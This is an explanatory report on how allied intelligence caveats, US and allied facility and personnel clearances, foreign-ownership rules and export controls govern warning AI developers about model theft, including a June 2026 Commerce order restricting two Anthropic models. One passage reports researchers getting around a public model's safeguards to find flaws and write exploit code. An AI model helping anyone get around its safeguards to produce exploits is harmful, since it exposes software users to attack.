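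A Canadian Eyes Only report would exclude the American staff of a developer with an office in Toronto or Montreal. It would also exclude any researchers in that office who were not Canadian citizens, which could be many of them.

New Zealand's equivalent is New Zealand Eyes Only, or NZEO, which keeps information from foreign nationals. An American parent company's staff could not see an NZEO report unless the originator changed the marking. GCSB's *NZISM V3.8* (2024), the government's information security manual, explains that New Zealand's agencies must follow the national classification system when they mark and handle information. NZEO is likely to affect AI developers less often than the other caveats, because few developers have large sites or research teams in New Zealand.

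### One report with two originators

Suppose GCHQ's tip describes the foreign service's plan to steal the developer's models and is marked SECRET – UK/US EYES ONLY. The NSA follows it up and finds the four hundred hostile addresses, which it approves for release to all of the Five Eyes. An American analyst then puts the tip and the addresses in separate paragraphs of one report.

The banner would be SECRET//FGI GBR//REL TO USA, GBR, plus any code for signals intelligence. Australia, Canada and New Zealand may receive the American paragraph but not the British one, so they cannot receive the whole report. The stricter caveat applies to the whole report because anyone who receives it can read all of it. The NSA cannot approve Australia's access to the British paragraph, even if it rewrites the tip in its own words, because the information is still British.

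If the NSA had marked its own paragraph NOFORN, GCHQ would still have its original tip but could not receive the American report based partly on it.

To warn the developer, officials would need permission for each paragraph. The permissions depend on whom they want to tell.

| Recipient | For the British paragraph | For the American paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| American head of security in San Francisco | GCHQ agrees that the Americans may tell a company | An American agency approves, after consulting the NSA if the report is ORCON |
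| British deputy in London | British officials approve under their own rules | The NSA agrees that Britain may tell a company |
| Data center manager in Australia | GCHQ agrees that Australia may have it and may tell a company | The NSA agrees that Australia may tell a company |

Each person would also have to be eligible to receive the information.

American officials may not always need GCHQ's consent to share its tip with a developer in San Francisco. Under the 1956 UKUSA text, the American board could approve American recipients itself, and it needed British consent only for those who would exploit the intelligence commercially. It is still sensible to ask GCHQ first, because Britain may have attached conditions to the tip, and an American official who ignored them would risk not receiving the next one.

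Asking takes time, and the American seven-day standard for routine requests does not bind GCHQ.

The agency might avoid the delay by removing the British paragraph and sending the developer only the addresses. That works if the NSA found them independently. If it knew where to look only because of the tip, Britain could reasonably object that the addresses would reveal its access to the foreign service's messages. Officials preparing the warning need to know how each fact was obtained and which agency wrote the paragraph.

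### When policy changes what allies share

Governments can also stop sharing for political or legal reasons. In August 2025, CBS News reported that Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, had told agencies in a July 20 memo to treat information and analysis on the peace talks between Russia and Ukraine as NOFORN. This kept it from the other Five Eyes governments. According to CBS, the order did not appear to stop the United States from giving Ukraine military intelligence for use in the field.

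Gabbard's order used an ordinary marking, but it applied the marking to a whole subject, whatever the source or sensitivity of a particular paragraph.

Three months later, in November 2025, CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence on boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean. American forces had begun destroying such boats in September, and CNN's sources said British officials believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit in them. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, called the story false, and the British government would not discuss intelligence matters. The evidence for this pause is therefore weaker than for Gabbard's memo, which CBS described in detail.

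If CNN's account is right, Britain could stop sending the reports without adding a new caveat. The 1956 UKUSA text provided for an almost unrestricted exchange, but either government could end the agreement at any time by giving notice.

Neither dispute concerned AI developers, and neither is known to have delayed a warning to one. But Britain could have similar doubts about sharing a tip on model theft if it expected the United States to respond with a cyberattack that British lawyers considered unlawful. American officials could also restrict intelligence on Chinese AI companies during trade talks with Beijing. In either case, the developer's London office might lose access to warnings it could have received a month earlier, even though its security and its staff's clearances had not changed.

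## How can a company receive classified threat information?

Even if GCHQ agrees that American officials may tell the San Francisco developer about the planned theft, the officials still need someone at the company whom they may lawfully tell. Agencies grant facility clearances to companies that do classified work for a government. If the developer does no such work, officials can sponsor individual employees for clearances or admit them to a single meeting. A meeting is quicker to arrange, but the employees usually leave without anything they can load into the company's monitoring software.

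### The contractor's route

American companies that hold classified information follow the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which is Part 117 in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) administers the manual for the Defense Department and for other agencies that have agreements with the department.

A developer cannot apply for its own facility clearance. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a section of Part 117 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the developer to have a sponsor, which must be a government contracting office or a company that already has a clearance. The developer must also need the access for a legitimate American or foreign government requirement. A developer that sells models to a defense agency might easily find a sponsor, even before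 it wins a contract, if bidders have to see classified material. A developer that only wants to know who is attacking it probably would not find one.

The company must be organized under American law, located in the United States and free of excessive foreign control. It also needs cleared people in three posts: the senior manager with ultimate authority over the facility, a security officer and an official who runs the insider threat program. One person can hold more than one post, but only US citizens can hold them, barring exceptional circumstances. Directors and other executives who could influence classified work need clearances too, unless the agency lets the board formally exclude them from access.

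The senior manager must make decisions "based on classified threat reporting". A cleared developer therefore has at least one person who can both see classified warnings and spend money to act on them.

A cleared company still needs the agency's separate approval to store classified material. The agency grants it after checking that the company can protect the material. Until then, employees have to read classified documents at a government site or another contractor's approved facility.

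A clearance does not entitle a company to every warning that concerns it, because Part 117 ties a contractor's need to know to tasks "essential to the fulfillment of a classified contract or program". If the developer had a clearance to install a model on a military network, officials could warn it of a threat to that network. They would find it harder to justify warning it of a plan to steal unreleased models from its commercial research servers, unless the government work depended on the same models.

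Companies that want to receive classified technical warnings electronically must meet further requirements. *DoD's DIB CS Program requirements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers the Defense Department's program for sharing cyber threat information with its contractors. A participant needs a facility clearance of at least Secret and a communications security account, through which the government supplies and tracks encryption equipment and keys. Electronic delivery comes closest to what a network defender wants, since a list of four hundred addresses could arrive as a file.

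Corporate structure can also keep a warning from the people who need it. If a subsidiary will do all the classified work, the Code of Federal Regulations allows the agency to exclude the parent from access instead of clearing it. A developer could therefore put its government work in a small subsidiary and keep its research staff out of the clearance process. But the subsidiary might then receive a warning about servers the parent runs and have no authority to pass it on.

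Outsiders often cannot tell which developers have a facility clearance, because contractors are not allowed to use one in their advertising. They can advertise jobs that require a personal clearance, which suggests, but does not prove, that they have a facility clearance.

### Companies without a classified contract

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13636* (2013) directed the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Director of National Intelligence to arrange for unclassified reports on cyber threats that identify a specific target, and it called for rapid delivery to that target. A company does not have to be a contractor to receive one, so the San Francisco developer would qualify simply because the foreign service had targeted it.

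Under the order, classified reports were for "critical infrastructure entities authorized to receive them". It defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A data center that runs hospital and banking systems might meet that test. A laboratory that trains new models is less likely to meet it, especially when the threat is theft, because the owner can still use a model after it is stolen.

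The order also required DHS to speed up clearances for employees of infrastructure owners, starting with the infrastructure at greatest risk. Officials could not put commercial information technology products on the list of that infrastructure, so a developer whose main product is a commercial model would have trouble claiming priority based on the model alone.

Later provisions make the definition less of an obstacle. The U.S. Code's *Clearances* requires DHS to open its clearance process to infrastructure owners and to "any other person that the Secretary determines appropriate". The Secretary of Homeland Security can therefore open the process to an AI company's head of security without first deciding that the company is infrastructure.

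The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13691* (2015) offers AI developers a way to seek classified threat information as a group. It encourages companies to form information sharing and analysis organizations, which can be based on a sector, a region or "any other affinity", including a response to a new threat. DHS can sign agreements with these organizations and decide whether they and their members are eligible for the clearances that the agreements require. AI developers could form an organization focused on model theft and ask DHS for such an agreement. Access to the most sensitive intelligence would still depend on the Director of National Intelligence.

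A company employee usually needs a federal official to nominate them for a clearance. DHS's *Private Sector Clearance Program for Critical Infrastructure*, an older privacy document, describes this process for Secret clearances. According to another DHS document, the application form asks for the person's relationship to the sector, a justification for access and whether the applicant is a US citizen. The developer's American head of security could apply if an official nominated her. But a Secret clearance would not be enough for a report marked TOP SECRET//SI, and her own clearance would not permit her company to store classified documents.

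Executive Order 13691 also led to the Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a participating company names a cleared contact, who keeps DHS informed about the company's eligibility and its cleared employees. DHS does most of the work that a contractor's own security officer would do. The program suits a company that needs occasional warnings, but other agencies do not have to accept approval under it as a facility clearance.

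### One-time briefings

Part 117 does not limit an agency's power to give its own classified information to any individual it designates. This exception allows short-term read-ins, in which officials grant someone access for a particular briefing, have them sign a nondisclosure agreement and end the access afterward. The agency must still follow the presidential orders on classification and personal access, and it needs the originator's consent to share information that is not its own.

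The FBI used this approach with American banks in 2013, after months of attacks on their websites. Reuters reported that the bureau gave scores of bank security officers and executives temporary clearances and brought them to more than 40 field offices for a classified video conference about who was behind the attacks. The banks did not need their own secure rooms or company-level clearances.

In a similar briefing, officials could tell the developer which foreign service was targeting its models and how seriously to take the threat. They would still have to prepare a separate version of the address list for the head of security to use at her office.

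### What counts as foreign control

A facility clearance is harder to get when a company is under what American officials call foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). This means that a foreign interest can direct or decide company matters in a way that could expose classified information or harm the company's performance of classified work. A foreign interest can be a government, a company organized under foreign law or any person who is not a US citizen or national. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, which sets rules for the agencies that grant clearances, also covers power that a foreign interest has not used but could use in the future.

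Neither rule sets a percentage of shares at which FOCI begins. Companies complete Standard Form 328, which asks about foreign holdings of 5 percent or more, and a positive answer prompts further review. DCSA's *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence* lists majority stakes, "substantial minority" stakes and any ownership by a foreign government among the factors the agency weighs. Officials also consider the company's compliance record, any record of espionage against American targets, the sensitivity of the information and the security agreements between the United States and the investor's country.

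Control can come from sources other than shares, such as a loan, a contract or heavy dependence on foreign income. Remedies include changing the contract, paying down the debt, finding more domestic customers or separating the part of the company that does classified work. An AI developer that rents most of its computing capacity from a foreign-owned firm might have to show that this supplier could not use the lease to interfere with a government contract.

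A company under FOCI is ineligible for a new clearance until it has safeguards in place. If it already has a clearance, the agency may leave it in effect while the two negotiate those safeguards, as long as the company acts in good faith and classified information does not appear to be at risk. When the company begins negotiating a merger with or takeover by a foreign buyer, it must tell the agency and include a plan for dealing with the buyer's influence.

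### From a board resolution to a voting trust

Part 117 gives officials five standard remedies for foreign ownership. They can combine them or devise others.

| Remedy | Investor's position | What the company or investor must do | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Cannot elect a director and has no right to a board seat | The board identifies the investor and its shares, certifies that it can keep the investor from classified information, and renews the certification each year | No special limit |
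| Security control agreement | Has a right to board representation, but Americans control the company | The company appoints at least one cleared US citizen as an outside director | No special limit |
| Special security agreement | Effectively owns or controls the company | The investor keeps a voice on the board but gives up majority representation | Extra approval for the most sensitive categories, unless an exemption applies |
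| Proxy agreement | Effectively owns or controls the company | The investor gives its voting rights to cleared US citizens | No special limit |
| Voting trust | Effectively owns or controls the company | The investor transfers legal title to its shares to cleared US trustees | No special limit |

The proxy agreement and the voting trust allow the most access because they take the most power from the owner. The proxy holders or trustees join the board and run the company independently, though the owner may keep a veto over major decisions such as a merger or the sale of the business. They must be US citizens living in the United States with no earlier involvement with the company or its owner.

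Under every remedy except a board resolution, the company also needs a permanent security committee of cleared directors. It usually has to limit what its foreign employees can see and keep its communications separate from the foreign owner's. It generally may not share an address with the owner.

These safeguards make sense for a factory that builds missile parts, but would be awkward for a British AI company with an American subsidiary and one security team across both countries. The agreement might allow the subsidiary to receive a warning, but it would limit the team's use of the shared email, chat and monitoring systems it normally relies on to respond.

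If a company cannot or will not accept a remedy, officials can grant it limited eligibility in exceptional circumstances. Limited eligibility covers one narrowly defined contract, agreement or circumstance, and normally requires an industrial security agreement with the investor's country. A government customer must also confirm that the access is essential. A foreign government can also sponsor the American subsidiary of a foreign company for access to that government's own secrets. This could help Britain warn a British company's office in California.

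Through its infrastructure program, DHS may sponsor an American company under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if DHS proposes safeguards and confirms that the information is releasable to the country involved. A British-controlled company therefore could not receive a warning marked NOFORN, but it might receive one marked REL TO USA, GBR. The information may not include nuclear secrets protected by the Atomic Energy Act. The other agencies that oversee industrial security must agree. If they don't, DHS can take the dispute to the President's national security adviser.

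### When a company needs a national interest determination

A special security agreement leaves the foreign owner with real influence, so officials treat five categories of information with extra care. Part 117 calls them proscribed information:

- Top Secret information
- communications security material, except for certain encryption equipment without secret keys
- Restricted Data, which concerns nuclear weapons and materials
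- information from special access programs, which have stricter controls than ordinary classified material
- sensitive compartmented information, which includes most detailed signals intelligence

A company under a special security agreement generally needs a national interest determination, an official finding that access is consistent with American national security interests, before it can receive information in any of the five categories. A Secret warning outside those categories does not require a determination, but a TOP SECRET//SI report generally does because it falls into two of them.

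The agency responsible for the company's clearance makes the determination when a government customer requires the access. It must also get agreement from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for compartmented intelligence, the Energy Department for Restricted Data or the NSA for communications security. Each has 30 days to answer, though a request for more information can extend the process. If one refuses, the company cannot receive the category of information that agency controls.

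Some companies wanted the government to abolish the requirement, but in 2018 the Information Security Oversight Office responded to public comments by streamlining it instead. Agencies now make the determination at the same time as they decide on the facility clearance, so it adds little delay unless one of the three other bodies has to agree. Those cases are likely to be the ones that matter for threat intelligence. The file of hostile addresses might itself be only Secret, but a foreign-owned contractor could still need the NSA's agreement for the communications security account used to receive it.

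A company controlled by a foreign government faces a further restriction. The U.S. Code's *Award of certain contracts to entities controlled by a foreign government* bars the Defense Department from giving such a company a contract that requires access to proscribed information, and bars the Energy Department from doing so under national security programs. The relevant secretary can waive the ban if the contract is essential to American national security interests. The ban depends on government control, so a sovereign fund's small, passive stake would not normally trigger it.

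### The exemption for allied owners

Some American subsidiaries of allied companies do not need a national interest determination. Congress created the exemption in section 842 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, and it took effect on October 1, 2020. Part 117 implements the exemption (Federal Register, 2020).

A company qualifies only if it meets every condition:

- It is a subsidiary located in the United States.
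- Its ultimate parent and every parent in between are located in countries that belong to the national technology and industrial base.
- It is subject to the FOCI requirements of the industrial security program.
- It operates under a special security agreement.

The national technology and industrial base is a legal grouping of research and defense organizations in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Canada (U.S. Code, *Definitions*). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), Congress added New Zealand in the defense act for fiscal year 2023 and has since asked the Pentagon to study adding Israel.

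As of July 2026, Part 117's definition of the industrial base still listed only the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. However, its definition of an eligible subsidiary refers to the statute that Congress amended. A New Zealand-owned company therefore has a good argument that it qualifies, because an outdated list in a regulation should not override the statute. The company would still be wise to get written confirmation from DCSA.

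A London company's American subsidiary would not meet the condition on intermediate parents if the company owned it through a holding company in Ireland or Luxembourg. The condition depends on where the parents are located and does not mention the nationality of their shareholders. A London parent with large investors from the Gulf might satisfy it, although officials would still consider those investors when deciding what safeguards to require.

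The exemption removes only one approval. The subsidiary still needs a sponsor, cleared managers, approved storage and the special security agreement, and its British parent gains no right to the intelligence. Another provision lets the Secretary of Defense exempt allied-owned organizations from some FOCI requirements, but only after a review, a report to Congress and a separate decision for each organization.

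### How the rules fit real AI companies

The leading American developers have foreign investors but no foreign parent company. Anthropic named Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority as investors in its September 2025 funding round. SoftBank, a Japanese group, held about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025. Holdings change with each funding round, so these figures serve only as examples of how the rules work.

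SoftBank's stake in OpenAI was large enough that OpenAI would have to report it on the standard form if it sought a clearance. Whether the stake amounted to FOCI would depend mainly on SoftBank's rights and its influence over management. If a foreign investor had no right to a board seat, a board resolution might be enough to address FOCI. If it could appoint a director but Americans still controlled the company, the likely remedy would be a security control agreement. Neither remedy limits the classification level of the intelligence a company can receive. Officials might worry more about a sovereign fund than a private investor with the same stake, because the fund's interests could overlap with those of its country's intelligence services.

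The allied exemption would not help these developers because they are not subsidiaries of foreign companies, but it might help some of their suppliers. London's Nscale could benefit if it put its West Virginia site in an American subsidiary under a special security agreement and had no parent outside the qualifying countries. An American subsidiary of Australia's Macquarie could also benefit. A company controlled by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, could not use the exemption because Singapore is not a qualifying country, and the restriction on companies under foreign government control could also apply.

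A British subsidiary such as Google DeepMind's London operation cannot get an American facility clearance, even if its parent is a cleared American company, because it is neither organized under American law nor located in the United States. It would have to receive classified threat information through the British government.

Ownership may soon matter even to developers without classified work. On May 7, 2026, the Defense Department proposed a rule that would extend FOCI reviews to more of its contractors and subcontractors, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Defense contractors must disclose thy owner*. In its comments, CODSIA (2026), a council of defense industry associations, supported the department's aim of protecting sensitive data. A developer that went through such a review would have documented its ownership before seeking a clearance, but the review would not give it access to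 intelligence.

### Britain, Australia and Canada

Britain's counterpart is the Facility Security Clearance, formerly called List X. A company needs one to hold SECRET or TOP SECRET government material on its own premises. As in the United States, the company needs an outside sponsor, either a government department or an existing cleared contractor, which must show that a contract requires the clearance. The company must also appoint a board member and a security controller responsible for the material, both of whom are normally British nationals.

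Foreign ownership does not automatically disqualify a British company. Officials examine who owns and directs it and can require safeguards that keep a foreign parent away from the classified work. They rely more on case-by-case judgment than on a published series of remedies like the American one. A London AI laboratory with an American parent could qualify if it had suitable government work, though national caveats would still apply to what it received. Ministers can also block the purchase of a British AI company or attach conditions to it under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, but this power does not clear anyone to see intelligence.

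Australia clears companies mainly through the Defence Industry Security Program. Its membership levels correspond to the classification of the material a company will handle. Members appoint a chief security officer and a security officer, and they report foreign ownership, control and influence, which the Department of Defence weighs case by case. Since 2019, companies have been able to apply before winning a defense contract. That could make the program easier for an Australian data center company to enter than the American program, but membership does not establish a need to know about a particular threat.

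In Canada, Public Services and Procurement Canada runs the main security program for contractors. A company needs a sponsor, a cleared company security officer and cleared senior officials, and the government separately approves its storage for classified information. Officials also evaluate foreign ownership for certain sensitive contracts, especially those involving communications security.

Canada also has a route that requires neither a contract nor a company clearance. Bill C-70, which became law in June 2024, allows the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) to disclose information to people and organizations outside government so that they can better resist threats to Canada's security. CSIS must already have given it to a federal department whose work the information concerns. The information may not identify a Canadian organization or include personal information about a Canadian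 citizen, a permanent resident or anyone else in Canada, except for details about the recipient.

CSIS could use this power to tell a developer's Toronto office that a foreign service was targeting its researchers and how that service approached them, but not to give the office manager the name of a researcher the service had already recruited. The third-party rule would still apply to any addresses that came from the NSA.

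## Which employees may see it?

Once an agency has a lawful way to warn the San Francisco developer, it must decide which employees may hear the warning. American officials decide this mainly by citizenship, while British officials give more weight to how long someone has lived in the United Kingdom. AI developers must also follow export laws, which treat some non-citizens as Americans. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used those laws to bar Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's newest models.

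### Clearances for American citizens

President Clinton's Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, reserves security clearances for US citizens. Naturalized citizens qualify on the same terms as people born in the country. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor's security officer checks proof of citizenship, such as a birth certificate or passport, and the employee completes a questionnaire for government investigators. Top Secret access requires a more thorough investigation than Secret access.

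If a warning is urgent, the agency can give a citizen temporary eligibility before the investigation ends, as long as it has no adverse information about the person. Temporary eligibility normally lasts no more than a year, and non-citizens cannot get it.

A developer with a classified contract cannot clear its whole security team just in case a warning comes later. It must request as few clearances as its work allows and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees". It also cannot request clearances for a subcontractor's staff, so a firm that runs a data center for the developer would have to arrange its own. The developer might end up with only a cleared head of security and two or three cleared colleagues, who could all be asleep if an intrusion started at 3 a.m. in California.

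### The limited access authorization

A contractor's non-citizen employee needs a limited access authorization (LAA), which the agency may grant only in rare cases. The employee must have "unique or unusual skills or expertise" urgently needed for a specific government contract. The agency must also find that no American who has a clearance, or could get one, is readily available.

An AI developer could meet the skills test more easily than most contractors, because only a few people may understand how a new model works. A Canadian researcher who had designed part of the model might qualify if the developer were adapting it for a military network. An engineer who searches network logs for hostile addresses probably would not qualify, since many cleared Americans can do that work.

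An LAA covers nothing above Secret. The regulation also excludes several kinds of information at any level:

- intelligence information
- information that another government supplied, or that the United States received from it in confidence
- information that a US disclosure official has not found releasable to the employee's country of citizenship
- communications security material and information about nuclear weapons

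NATO information has its own procedure.

Because an LAA excludes intelligence, it does not cover most of the warnings an AI developer would want. A report based on a foreign service's intercepted messages is intelligence information on any ordinary reading, so an LAA would not let the Indian engineer in San Francisco see it. A British engineer in the same office could not see it under an LAA either, even if the report were marked REL TO USA, GBR. An LAA could still cover other classified facts about a project, such as a weakness military engineers had found in the network where the model would run.

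Applying for a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) is slow, given how little access it grants. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the contractor first needs a written disclosure decision or an export license from the State Department. The official responsible for the government contract must endorse the request. The contractor also needs an approved plan for keeping the employee away from anything the LAA doesn't cover, which may involve special badges, escorts and a separate work area. The employee then undergoes the type of investigation used for Top Secret, even though an LAA allows access only up to Secret.

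The LAA ends with the project, and DCSA treats any access outside its scope as a compromise of classified information. DCSA's guidance is slightly more permissive than the regulation in allowing access to another government's information if that government consents in writing.

The developer's British deputy faces a further obstacle because he works in London. DCSA prohibits contractors from assigning foreign employees outside the United States to programs that involve classified access.

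### Permanent residents and dual nationals

US permanent residents (green card holders) cannot get a clearance, however long they have lived in the country, so they need an LAA. Applying for citizenship does not change this until the government grants it.

An American on a developer's security team who has a second nationality still counts as an American for these purposes, and can hold a clearance and read a NOFORN report. Under the government's clearance guidelines, a second citizenship is not disqualifying by itself. Officials look at whether the person has tried to hide it and whether ties to the other country create a conflict of interest.

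A second foreign nationality can only reduce what an employee may see. Under a Defense Department checklist published by STIG Viewer (2025), inspectors must confirm that information shared under a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) is releasable to the person's "country or countries of citizenship". If an engineer is both Canadian and French, approval for release to Canada alone is not enough.

### Three definitions of a foreigner

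Export laws apply when a developer shares controlled technology with its own staff. The Commerce Department's rules treat giving such technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export." *Deemed Export FAQs*, an older guide from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that a company generally needs a license only if it would need one to send the same technology to that country. The State Department applies a similar rule to weapons and military technical data through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

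Both sets of export rules exempt permanent residents, but NOFORN does not. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the two sets differ on which countries count when a foreign person has held several nationalities. The table applies all three rules to a Canadian citizen who is a permanent resident of the United States.

| Rule | Who is foreign | Which country counts | The Canadian permanent resident |
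|---|---|---|---|
| NOFORN | Everyone without US nationality | Irrelevant, because the marking excludes all countries | Foreign, and may not see the report |
| Commerce Department's deemed-export rule | Everyone except US citizens and nationals, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum | The most recent citizenship or permanent residency | Not foreign, and needs no license |
| State Department's arms export rules | Everyone except the same groups | Every citizenship the person holds or has held, and any current permanent residency | Not foreign, and needs no license |

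A Canadian employee could be allowed to work on the developer's most sensitive export-controlled code but be barred from an official's NOFORN briefing about a plot to steal it.

The answers also differ for a colleague on a work visa who was born an Indian citizen and later became British. The Commerce Department would treat her as British. Under the arms rules, a release to her would count as an export to both India and the United Kingdom. For an LAA, officials would ask whether the information was releasable to the United Kingdom, her only current citizenship.

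Most unclassified threat warnings are unlikely to need an export license. Commerce defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and a list of hostile addresses does not obviously fit that definition. A detailed account of a new hacking tool might fit, so a developer's lawyers may want to check it before it goes to foreign staff. DCSA does not accept an LAA as an export authorization, so the developer could still need a license to share the account with an employee who holds one.

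### British vetting and allied clearances

The main British clearances are Security Check, for regular access to SECRET material, and Developed Vetting, for regular access to TOP SECRET. Neither is generally limited to British citizens, but some jobs are, including most intelligence agency posts. Vetting officials normally expect applicants to have lived in the United Kingdom for about five years for Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, so that there is enough of a record to investigate, but they can accept a shorter period in some cases. As in the United States, applicants need a sponsor.

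An Indian researcher who had lived in London for six years could hold a British clearance, but would still be subject to national caveats such as UK EYES ONLY. After six years in San Francisco, the same researcher could get an American clearance only by becoming a citizen. An American manager who moved to London last year might have trouble meeting the British residence test.

Allies accept each other's clearances only to a limited extent. One government can assure another, through official channels, that a named person or company holds a clearance at a certain level. The second government can rely on that assurance when it shares information, but it does not have to treat the person as one of its own cleared citizens. DCSA asks for a foreign clearance certificate, if there is one, as part of an LAA application. For work on a NATO contract, DCSA requires the employee's own government to confirm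 the clearance, and the resulting access covers only that contract. It also requires contractors to have a foreign company's clearance reverified every year.

If the deputy in London has passed a Security Check, American officials can accept Britain's judgment that he is trustworthy, but they must still decide whether to release the report.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The Commerce Department provided the clearest test so far of a nationality rule inside an AI developer. In early June 2026, Anthropic had two new models built on the same technology: Claude Fable 5, which was open to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted and was available to a smaller group of users.

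Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered deemed exports, so it also applied to foreigners inside the United States.

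Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disagreed with the government about the danger, saying that the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. But it complied, and that night it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans, while keeping its older models available.

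Anthropic shut out Americans because it could not tell them apart from foreigners quickly enough. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic's statement referred to "any foreign national", which would ordinarily include permanent residents. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter used the definition in the export rules, which exempts them. A Canadian researcher with a green card could apparently have kept working on the models, while a Canadian on a work visa needed a license. The visa holder's country would also have mattered in an ordinary deemed-export case, but this order treated Canadian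 and Chinese citizens alike.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organizations on an approved list and "their foreign national employees, or to Anthropic's foreign national employees". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of organizations at more than 100, all American. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so the license requirement still applied to that model. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

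On June 30, the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for releasing models. The department reserved the right to require licenses again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### Was the order lawful for employees?

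No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged it in June but dropped the case after access returned. By then, lawyers had raised serious doubts about the department's authority. A customer who queries a model receives an answer but not the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that in three earlier advisory opinions, the bureau had treated remote use of software as outside the export rules when no technology or source code was transferred.

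The government had a counterargument, because a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it an enormous number of questions. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing because engineers can also work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs.

The case for controlling some of Anthropic's own staff was stronger. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights and enough computing power can run it, so Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the weights the clearest fit for export law. Controlling them would affect hardly any customers, but it would affect employees who work directly with the weights and are neither citizens nor permanent residents. He warned that these employees might include researchers needed to fix the weakness that had alarmed the government. Little is public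 about how Anthropic divided that work between June 12 and June 26.

### What carries over to threat intelligence

The order was an export control on two AI models, not a rule about intelligence, and it is not evidence that any agency withheld a warning from Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic already had the models and had to stop sharing them, whereas a developer affected by NOFORN does not receive the report unless officials approve a cleared citizen to read it.

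That difference removes the problem that forced the shutdown. Before sharing anything, officials check the citizenship of everyone who needs a clearance, and a developer with three cleared employees can identify them without software. NOFORN is also stricter than the order was, because it excludes permanent residents.

A commentator in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that a blunt nationality restriction could "slow patching" and "fracture teams" at companies that rely on foreign engineers. A NOFORN warning would divide a security team in the same way if its American members could not tell their foreign colleagues why they wanted a server shut down. Shared tools make the division harder to maintain. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for foreign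 employees who could reach the models through internal software. A developer would need a similar check before putting a restricted warning into any system its foreign staff could search.

The second letter is a possible precedent for a more flexible rule. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees because of where they worked, regardless of their country. An agency might want to do the same when a whole security team needs a warning. But Lutnick was relaxing his own requirement. An intelligence agency would need the originator's permission, and for a classified report it would still face the limits on non-citizens' access.

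### Can a developer sort its staff by citizenship?

US law generally forbids a developer from avoiding these difficulties by hiring only American citizens for its security team. Section 1324b of Title 8 of the U.S. Code (2020) protects citizens, nationals, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents from discrimination based on citizenship status. Permanent residents lose this protection if they do not apply for naturalization within six months of becoming eligible. People on temporary work visas lack this protection, though separate bans on national-origin discrimination can still apply to them.

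As an exception under the law, an employer may discriminate by citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A contractor filling a job that needs a clearance can usually rely on this exception. The industrial security rules tell contractors to make every effort to keep non-citizens out of duties that may require classified access. The exception does not cover a whole department because one or two of its members attend secret briefings.

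A developer with no classified contract has a weaker case. Nothing requires it to receive classified warnings, so a rejected applicant could argue that the company chose to create a citizens-only job. The company could reply that the post exists to receive the warnings, and that the executive order on clearances leaves it no other way to fill it. The company would be safer if a government agreement stated the citizenship requirement in writing.

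The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains that export rules contain no hiring requirements and do not justify limiting jobs to citizens either. An employer may need a license before it shares controlled technology with a worker, but that is separate from whether it may hire the worker. Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under US Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2024) reports that the department has continued to investigate companies that get this wrong.

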